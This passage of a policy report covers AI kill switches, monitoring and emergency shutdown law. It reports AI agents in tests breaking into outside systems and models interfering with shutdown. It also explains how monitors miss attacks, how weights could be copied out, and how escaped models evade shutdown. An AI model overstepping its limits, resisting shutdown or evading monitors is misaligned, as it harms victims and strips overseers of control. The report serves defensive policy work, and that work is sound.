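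Overall progress has been fast but steady. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of what models can do. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The jump in research that Claude led therefore hasn't produced a comparable jump in results. It still might, since new research can take months to reach a finished model. Amodei wrote in September that AI improving itself "is starting to happen across the industry".

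Even without a loop, AI changes quickly compared with the law. Anthropic waited more than five months for one court to decide its case against the Pentagon, and more than six for the other. Over roughly the same period, the share of research that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Australia's bill will reach parliament at least half a year after the break-in that prompted it.

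Governments can move much faster when they already have the legal power to act. Judge Lin suspended the sanctions on Anthropic 17 days after it sued, and the Commerce Department's June order took effect within hours. Delay is therefore mainly a problem for dangers that no current law covers. Legislators could prepare for some of these by deciding in advance what would trigger action. Just Security proposes letting regulators pause a release when a model crosses a defined threshold.

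But that proposal would leave training and internal testing alone, so it would have prevented neither of OpenAI's break-ins.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration's main answer to these incidents was a one-page agreement. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of control that each company should have:

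- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

This would probably help if companies took it seriously. An OpenAI team assigned to test the company's monitoring might have found the gaps before July. The board committee would also warn directors in writing, so they couldn't later claim they had never seen the warning.

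The government, however, can't force the signatories to keep to the accord. It isn't a law or a procurement contract, and it sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, pass an easy test and send the results to its own directors. Leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

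Officials might have one indirect way to enforce the agreement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and has done so against firms that broke published privacy promises. If a signatory falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, the commission could investigate. But it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a vague promise, such as one to monitor adequately.

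On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and the commission's chairman is one of its leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

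At a meeting on 3 December, more than two months after signing the accord, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. These deadlines make compliance easier to check, but a company that misses them will face embarrassment at most.

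Voluntary terms can be a step towards law. The signatories agreed to develop shared standards, and the accord allows for Congress to adopt them later. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers are already discussing mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation. The accord could also delay a law if enough lawmakers decide that the industry is handling the problem.

### Signs to watch

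The accord's deadlines offer an early test. The government will know more than it did in 2026 if the companies name their auditors, let them choose what to examine and allow them to report to officials. If the auditors' findings stay with the boards, the government will still depend on leaks and voluntary disclosures.

The time between an incident and the first official warning is easy to measure. It was 12 weeks for the Medicare break-in, and under a working reporting law it should fall to days. A rise in reported incidents may not be bad news, because developers could be looking harder for them. If victims and journalists keep finding incidents before developers report them, officials have much less reason to assume that a company with nothing to report has had no incidents.

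Governments could also measure their dependence by asking every agency how long it would take to replace its main AI supplier. A threat to cancel the contract would be believable if replacement took two weeks, but close to a bluff if it took two years. Even a quick replacement would gain officials little if every other supplier set the same terms.

The most worrying combination would be AI leading a growing share of AI research while the models' reasoning becomes harder for evaluators to read. Officials would then have less time to act and understand less about the models. Outsiders can see the first trend in developers' published figures, but they can confirm the second only if companies give them access to unreleased models.

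A general rule would test a government's control over frontier developers better than another order against one company. A government has leverage over the industry if it can require every developer to open its training runs to inspection and fine any that refuses. The US government has shown that it can make one company withdraw a product, but it hasn't yet tried to make all frontier developers accept a rule they dislike.

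## What a working kill switch would need

A lawful order to switch off an AI system achieves nothing unless somebody can carry it out. One large switch can stop every machine in a factory, but an AI system may run on thousands of chips in several buildings, and different organisations may control the model, the internet connection and the electricity. A kill switch for AI therefore must be a set of prepared measures for slowing, suspending or stopping a system. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, calls it "more of an aspiration than a reality".

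### Where to stop a system

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible measures into levels. Each level has an owner with the technical means to act, who isn't necessarily the developer. The table applies this approach to seven levels. The times are rough estimates and start when someone decides to act.

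| Level | Who controls it | How fast it works | What it stops | What else breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer, or a firm that resells the model | Seconds | One customer's use | That customer's legitimate work |
| Model service | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model | Minutes to hours | Everyone's use of one model through that service | Every business that relies on the model |
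| Agent software | Whoever runs the agent | Seconds, if they can reach it | The agent's use of its tools and logins | Tasks it leaves half finished |
| Network | The developer, the data centre or an internet provider | Minutes | Traffic to and from chosen addresses | Other services at those addresses |
| Chip | The data-centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Work on the chosen chips | Other jobs on the same chips |
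| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Everything in the building | Unrelated customers' services |
| Power supply | The operator or the grid company | Seconds from inside, possibly days from outside | Everything in the building | Unsaved data, and sometimes equipment |

Most levels offer both narrow and broad measures. An engineer can block one internet address or thousands, and an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole building.

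Cutting a data centre's grid power does not shut it down immediately. The Indian Express (2026) notes that data centres have robust backup systems, so one that loses its grid connection can run on batteries and generators until the fuel runs out. Shutting it down sooner requires someone inside to open the breakers.

The agent software, often called the harness, connects a model to tools such as a web browser and feeds the results back to it. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen writes that if OpenAI cuts off its model, the harness can switch to one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer. A harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere, so Nguyen thinks that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch works.

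That goes too far for most incidents. A harness needs a computer to run on, and it usually needs passwords or access keys to do anything harmful, so defenders can target either. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product that halts a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and blocks the agent's credentials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the product only controls agents that a company has connected to it.

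None of the measures in the table deletes the model, so anyone who still has the weights can start it again. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "technically trivial" and a global one "almost impossible". Whether a shutdown works usually depends on how many places the model is running in and whether anyone knows where they are.

### One shutdown from start to finish

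Suppose a criminal pays for an account with a commercial AI service and uses its agents to break into a clinic chain's computers. To stop the attack, somebody has to detect it, trace it, find every copy of the agents, choose a countermeasure, reach whoever controls that countermeasure and carry it out. Afterwards they have to check that it worked, keep the evidence and restore normal service.

Detection depends on monitoring that is already running. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring system after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor now reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI told Axios that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this attack, which makes it easier to catch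 than a new one.

Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, and ordinary criminals may be clumsier. But running the same monitor more often would do little about the attacks it missed in all ten runs.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose a developer handles 10 million agent sessions a day, of which ten are attacks. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. The developer can pause those sessions and apologise, but it can't shut down a data centre for every alarm. Broad measures therefore need much stronger evidence than narrow ones, and collecting that evidence takes time.

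Next, somebody has to trace the attack to an account. The clinics see only the addresses of some rented servers, and the developer, who sees a customer's requests, may not know which clinics are under attack. Matching the addresses to the requests requires detailed logs, a way for victims to ask about them, and checks on customers' identities. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* proposed such checks for customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

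The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese developers may help with tracing, although officials wrote it for another purpose. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. An investigator could use these records to find out who was renting a suspicious cluster. A licence is necessary when a data centre gives a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but a criminal using a few agents would rent far less.

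The criminal may have other accounts, so the developer has to look for accounts with the same payment details, addresses or habits. It also needs an up-to-date list of everywhere its model runs, including copies on cloud partners' servers and in military networks.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise choosing the least disruptive measure or combination of measures that will halt the incident. Here that probably means suspending the linked accounts and cancelling their access keys. If the criminal bought access through another software company, only that company may be able to tell him apart from its honest customers. The developer then needs a contact there who answers at night. A public email address is a poor substitute, as OpenAI found when its Medicare warning went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The contact also needs a way to confirm who is calling, or a hoaxer could get a hospital's account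 suspended.

The person on duty should already have permission to act. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies have "no prayer". Engineers also have to turn off automatic restarts before they stop the agent, because cloud software often restarts a program that stops unexpectedly.

To verify the shutdown, the developer should check its own records and ask the clinics whether the attack has ended. If the attack continues, the criminal may have moved to another company's model, and the developer should warn its competitors. It can do this much faster if the companies have already agreed on what they may share.

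Investigators will want to know what the agents took. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, so it is better to disconnect it from the network first if there is time. Continuously copying logs to a separate system protects them from the attacker and from mistakes by a hurried engineer.

Restoring service also takes preparation. The clinics have to change stolen passwords before they reconnect, and the developer needs a quick appeals process for customers it suspended by mistake.

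In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said their organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The survey came from Kiteworks, a security software company that benefits from such worries, but the company had predicted only 60%.

### An unreleased model outside its test environment

Suspending an account works against the criminal because he is a customer. It would not stop an unreleased model that gets out of a test and attacks someone, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, because such a model has no customer accounts to suspend.

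The victim will also find it hard to trace the attack, since nothing connects it to a product on sale. The developer can trace the attack only if it monitors training and internal tests as closely as it monitors customers. Developers could help by keeping a register of current tests and the internet addresses those tests use, and letting a public agency search it when a victim reports something strange.

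Finding every copy is harder than in the clinic attack. If the model is still running on the developer's chips and reaching the outside world through the internet, the developer can stop it by disconnecting the test cluster. But programs that the agents left on other computers may keep running, and a harness among them could connect to a different model. If someone or something has copied the weights to an outside machine, the developer's controls can't stop that copy.

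Slow connections can help prevent such a copy. If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them out at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the cluster to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes just over nine days, which gives the monitors a much better chance of noticing. The limit has to be in place before the incident. It also does little to prevent hacking, because commands take up far less data than weights.

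Feldgoise and colleagues think that responding to an escape the developer hasn't noticed may require broader measures and more coordination. The developer might have to stop all its agent tests because it can't tell which one is responsible. Hosting companies may have to disconnect rented servers, and victims in several countries may have to search their own networks, but no single company can order all of them to act.

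In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, computer scientist Nicolas Papernot describes an even worse case, in which AI spreads a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Defenders would have to stop all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device". Vermeer has explored using "hunter/killer" AI agents to track down a rogue system. That idea is very speculative, and the agents would have to enter other people's computers, so a mistake could cause a second incident.

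Verifying a shutdown is the weakest step. A developer can show that its test cluster is off, but it can't easily prove that nothing remains elsewhere. Complete records of the cluster's outgoing traffic would give officials some confidence. Without them, officials could only watch for another attack.

### A published open-weight model

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and months later researchers find that the model can help a novice attack water-treatment plants. The company can withdraw the file and warn the public, but it can't switch off the copies people have already downloaded, because it has no connection to them and no list of who has them.

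Victims can still detect attacks, and investigators may trace one to a particular server. They can then block its address, seize it, or ask the hosting company to disconnect it. This stops one user, but others may be running the model on a university cluster or a machine with no internet connection.

Hosting sites can remove the weights, which prevents some new downloads. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model, but users may have altered it and given it a new name. To recognise it, the companies would need to inspect customers' work much more closely than many customers would accept.

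A very large model needs expensive chips, so much of its use may take place in data centres whose operators know their customers. A government could restrict the model in those data centres, leaving only a smaller number of private copies in use. This protection weakens as people find ways to run the model on cheaper equipment.

The most useful emergency response may therefore be to protect the water plants, for example by repairing their software and disconnecting their controls from the internet. Officials who want to be able to shut a model down have to decide that before its developer publishes the weights.

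### Finding chips

Every copy of a model needs chips to run, no matter who holds the copy, so some researchers want to build controls into the chips themselves, starting with a way to locate them.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a delay-based check works. A trusted "landmark" server sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures the round-trip time, *t*. If the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be at most *v* × *t*/2 from the server.

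Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply in four milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 kilometres. If the chip were in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, its reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make the reply travel faster, so a moved chip can't appear closer than it is unless someone has copied the secret key that proves its identity. But a slow connection can make an honest owner look suspicious.

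Researchers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100 chips, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates this approach as the most promising. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In an emergency, officials would also need to know what the chip is running.

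In December 2025 Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can estimate which country a chip is in from communication delays. In early November 2026 it made the tool compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to be official partners. By default the tool did not share locations with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-American cloud companies that rent out its data-centre chips, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports. Nvidia will also send inspectors, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

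The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require some kind of check on exported chips. In March an industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's new rules for cloud companies make Foster's account more plausible.

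By early December the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement and lets it choose between electronic checks and alternatives such as periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random, since owners who expect a visit can move evidence. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason.

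The act wouldn't require a kill switch, according to a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, a September CSET study found that electronic location checks were the most efficient and economical method, but that they give a warning only after smuggling has happened and can't disconnect a chip.

### Licences that expire

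A chip could also be designed to work only while it has a valid licence. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licences" that data centres would have to renew regularly. RAND proposed a similar scheme called offline licensing. A protected part of the chip would check that a licence carried the right digital signature, and would shut the chip down or slow it when the licence ran out. The licensing authority would stop a dangerous system by not renewing the licences for its chips.

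The length of each licence determines how long a chip could keep running after the authority decides to stop it. With 30-day licences, that would be up to 30 days, or 15 on average, which would be useless against a fast attack. Nitzberg suggests a signal that arrives every minute, so a chip would stop within a minute of the signal ending. But if the authority's own servers failed for two minutes, every chip that depended on them would stop too.

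A narrower RAND proposal, "fixed set", would let chips work only with a particular group of other chips. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) explains that this would prevent someone from combining many small devices into a supercomputer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists limits on connections between chips among its data-centre controls. Such limits could hold back large training runs but wouldn't stop a small group of chips from running a trained model.

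Governments can't rely on any of this yet. Sharma (2026) writes in *'Kill switch'* that ordinary commercial chips usually have no remote off switch, and that no major chip maker has publicly acknowledged disabling chips in use over an export violation. Related technology exists, but CNAS says that engineers would have to strengthen it against determined attackers. The Indian Express reports that redesigning chips could take years. Even then, chips already in use would keep working without a licence. Ynet reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require chips to have a valid licence to run.

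### The danger of the switch itself

A switch that can stop thousands of data centres would be an attractive target. A hostile state that stole the licensing authority's signing key could approve chips that officials wanted to stop. Without the key, it could still shut down data centres if it could block the messages that renew their chips' licences.

CNAS (2024) cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a back door that let officials read private data. The chip turned out to have serious security flaws. Nvidia's public position on its own chips is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." That position also helps it sell to foreign governments and companies that don't want Washington to be able to turn off their chips.

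Attackers have targeted emergency shutdown equipment before. In 2017, hackers used malware called Triton to break into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They triggered a shutdown, apparently by accident, but could have used control of the system to disable protection against an explosion.

Designers could reduce the risk by dividing a signing key among five organisations and requiring any three to cooperate, so that a thief would have to break into at least three. They could also give chips overlapping licences, so that a short outage wouldn't shut them down. Both precautions make the switch slower. Location checks are much safer if a thief takes them over, because a system that only measures distance can't turn off a hospital's chips.

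### What chemical plants do

Refineries and chemical plants already use emergency shutdown systems that engineers call safety instrumented systems. Sensors measure temperature or pressure, a controller checks whether the readings have crossed a limit, and if they have, valves or breakers stop the process.

The shutdown equipment is normally independent of the equipment that runs the plant. If both used the same pressure sensor, a fault in that sensor could cause a danger and also hide it from the shutdown equipment. OpenAI's monitor isn't independent in this way, because it relies on reasoning written by the model it monitors. In tests, AI systems have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a kill switch shouldn't depend on the system to comply. It could use separate measurements of network traffic, electricity use and access to passwords, and separate hardware to cut the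 connection.

Plants also test their shutdown equipment regularly, because a valve that nobody uses can stick without anyone noticing. If a device develops *λ* hidden failures a year and engineers test it every *T* years, the chance that it won't work when they need it is roughly *λT*/2. For a valve that sticks once in 50 years (*λ* = 0.02), that chance is about 1% with yearly tests and about 10% with a test every ten years. An AI shutdown plan can also stop working unnoticed after staff leave, passwords change or engineers move a model to new servers.

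The lowest of the four standard reliability grades for these systems requires a safety function to work at least nine times in ten. Anthropic's monitoring never caught as many as half of the simulated attacks. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI monitors have to detect deliberate deception and boiler sensors don't. But it suggests that AI monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be the only trigger for a shutdown.

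Industrial designers want equipment to fail safely. For example, a spring may close a fuel valve if the power goes out. Nitzberg's minute-by-minute signal works on the same principle. To avoid needless shutdowns, many plants use three sensors and shut down only when at least two detect a problem. A developer could similarly let one monitor pause an agent but require signals from two independent monitors before disconnecting a data centre.

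Shutting a system down isn't always safe. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but they still needed cooling, and the tsunami knocked out most of the backup power. Shutting down an AI system that people depend on can also be dangerous.

### Hospitals, banks and power grids

Papernot expects kill switches that cut computing power to become harder to use as organisations automate more of their work, because they would also stop legitimate uses. A hospital that uses AI to write up doctors' notes can go back to typing them, but if it also uses the model to catch dangerous drug combinations, it needs another check within minutes. A bank that loses its fraud detection has to delay honest payments or let more stolen money through. A grid operator might lose its best demand forecast on the coldest evening of the year.

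Customers can't rely on their contracts to protect them if a model is shut down. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that has become unlawful and exclude its liability for the resulting losses, according to a guide for British businesses on Mondaq. Running the model in a British data centre wouldn't prevent a shutdown, since the company can disconnect the service from abroad. The guide recommends testing fallback plans and using older models where they are good enough, because officials are less likely to switch those off.

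Switching to another provider, the obvious fallback, may fail in a large emergency. If thousands of organisations switch at once, the second provider may not have enough chips. If both models share the flaw that caused the shutdown, officials may have to stop both. Essential services therefore also need a way to work without a frontier model, such as older software, a smaller model on their own computers or staff who still know the manual procedure.

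A harness that keeps a clinic's appointments running by switching to another provider's model could also keep a malicious agent running. Providers could deal with this by checking essential customers in advance and refusing unfamiliar agents that arrive from a service that has just shut down.

Developers could also keep an older, well-tested model running on separate chips for hospitals and utilities, so that officials could stop the newest model without cutting them off. Anthropic's older models stayed available during the June shutdown, but a plan for essential services would need reserved computing power and a current list of who was entitled to use it.

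Companies may hesitate to use a switch even when it works. *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* reports Vermeer's point that closing a data centre exposes its owner to liability and angry customers. If the people in charge aren't liable for the damage they fail to prevent, he thinks it may never be rational for them to use the switch. Fallback systems would make that choice easier. If hospitals practised working without AI for a day every year, neither a company nor an official would have to risk patients' lives to stop a dangerous model.

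## Who should be able to order a shutdown

A developer's engineers usually know a system best and can stop it fastest, but their employer may lose money whenever they do. Government officials don't have that financial conflict, but they may know much less about the system and may have political reasons to stop it. In 2026 American lawmakers proposed several ways to divide the decision between companies and government, but none had become law by early December.

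### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu argues in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that a person who did the same thing would have committed a felony. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes another supporter, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes human control.

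The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. It would apply only to AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The developer would also have to be offering the technology to others, for example through a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

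A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving essential work to an earlier version.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

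- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Obtaining its own model weights without permission is one example.

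Nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke failures in a controlled environment.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and operating records, tell affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

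A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for an order.

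### Would it have covered Hugging Face?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover the break-in that preceded it. The agents that carried it out used an unreleased OpenAI model, and the attack began during a test.

The unreleased model may be the smaller problem. To count as a covered company, a developer must offer technology to third parties, but a covered system only has to cost enough to build. If OpenAI's other products made it a covered company, the Secretary could arguably give it an order about a model that no customer had used.

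The revenue test is a bigger problem. If officials apply it to each model separately, a model released in June 2026 can't qualify that year, because it earned nothing in 2025. Developers replace their best models so often that many would be out of date before the bill covered them. A court might reasonably count a company's revenue from all its covered systems together, but Congress could settle the question by adding a few words to the bill.

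The testing exclusion causes the most difficulty. OpenAI wrote that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", which sounds like structured testing. Officials could reply that Hugging Face's computers were not part of any controlled environment. OpenAI could also argue that hacking wasn't an unintended goal because it had told the models to hack, even though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Officials and OpenAI could argue about this for weeks while the agents were still running.

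Some exclusion makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour so that they can fix it, and developers would have a reason to test less if every failed test could lead to a shutdown. The bill could exclude only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment, so that an attack on somebody else's computers would not be exempt.

Even with that change, the government would have been too late to stop the attack, which ended before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. An order on 21 July could still have suspended the models and preserved all the records for outside researchers.

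In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August. The bill requires a company to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, so Homeland Security should have heard by 27 August, unless the incident was part of a structured test. That is two weeks before OpenAI told Australia, but the bill wouldn't oblige American officials to pass on the warning.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

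Lieu's bill would not have authorised the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, because the only thing reported was a way around a model's safeguards, which is not a covered incident. If testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Secretary would have to wait for a covered incident before acting, and by then someone might have what they needed to make the weapon. The bill would let the Secretary act if a model took its own weights, but not if a person stole them.

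But an incident does not have to hurt anyone. If a model hid an action from its monitors while a customer was using it, the Secretary could intervene immediately. The bill is therefore better suited to a model that shows early signs of escaping control than to one that works as designed but could help a murderer.

Its emergency power also applies only to the company that had the incident. Suppose a hidden flaw affects models from three developers and causes an incident at one. The Secretary could order that company to act but would have no clear power over the other two. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should be able to "pull the plug" on several companies at once. That would help with a shared flaw, but a mistaken order would do far more damage.

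The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year. These updates could fix some of the drafting problems, but they would also let the Secretary, who issues the orders, decide which companies might receive them. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights but doesn't host the model might be outside the bill at first and be covered after an update.

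### What it would cost to refuse

A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Over a full year that is

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion.

If OpenAI's revenue is about $70 billion a year, as unconfirmed press reports suggest, the fine would take about a tenth of it. A developer that expected to win an enormous market might still be willing to pay. Thirty days of defiance would cost $600 million, about 0.04% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI's investors were considering.

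The same fine would be crushing for the smallest companies the bill covers. One with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. A daily fine set as a share of revenue would put more equal pressure on large and small developers.

Besides imposing the fine, which would require notice and a hearing, officials could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a judge to order compliance. The judge could jail people for contempt if they disobeyed. The threat of jail might deter an executive who would be willing to pay $600 million of shareholders' money.

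### Other people who could decide

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier criticise kill-switch proposals for leaving it dangerously unclear who decides, what they can switch off, and when doing so is justified. The main federal bills differ widely on these questions.

| Bill | Who decides | When | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Use of the system, and possibly other activities |
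| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Development, release or internal use |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer chooses | Its own advanced models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in advance | Before release | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced development |

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wants companies to control the shutdown switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would require one in any advanced model sold in the United States. This avoids giving officials a new way to punish a company, and it could save time because the developer wouldn't have to persuade a government department first. But developers can already turn off their own services, and leaving the decision to them does little to address the risk that a company will keep a profitable model running when it should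 be shut down.

California's legislature passed a somewhat tougher bill in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to completely shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train, including during training. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that cheaper, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that regulating only the most expensive ones might give the public a false sense of security. His objection also applies to Lieu's bill, which uses the same $100 million figure. A cost threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but it is only a rough measure of danger.

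The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would leave less to an official's judgement in an emergency. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring, include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secure systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down.

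If a model had to meet only one criterion, the ban could cover products people use today, because existing models already speed up AI research and some have broken into secure systems. If a model had to meet every criterion, developers might get very close to superintelligence before the ban applied. Congress would also have to decide what the new agency must do before development could resume.

### The FRONTIER Act

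Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote a bill that deals with many of the gaps in Lieu's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes an emergency power that covers training and internal use as well as public release. The Secretary of Commerce could use it without waiting for an incident.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary would need a written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to be helping someone develop or release a weapon, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight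 in certain ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

An order based on a preliminary determination would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would have the burden of justifying the order at an expedited hearing, and the company could then go to a federal district court.

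The power to investigate is much broader than the power to suspend models. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay by a non-lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. To suspend the models, though, the Secretary would have to show that they might soon contribute to a disaster on the scale the bill describes. That seems arguable for agents that can break into other companies, but it is far from certain.

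The maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order is $10 million a day for each violation, which is lower than Lieu's. But wilful violations would also be crimes, which might worry executives more.

### Prospects in Congress

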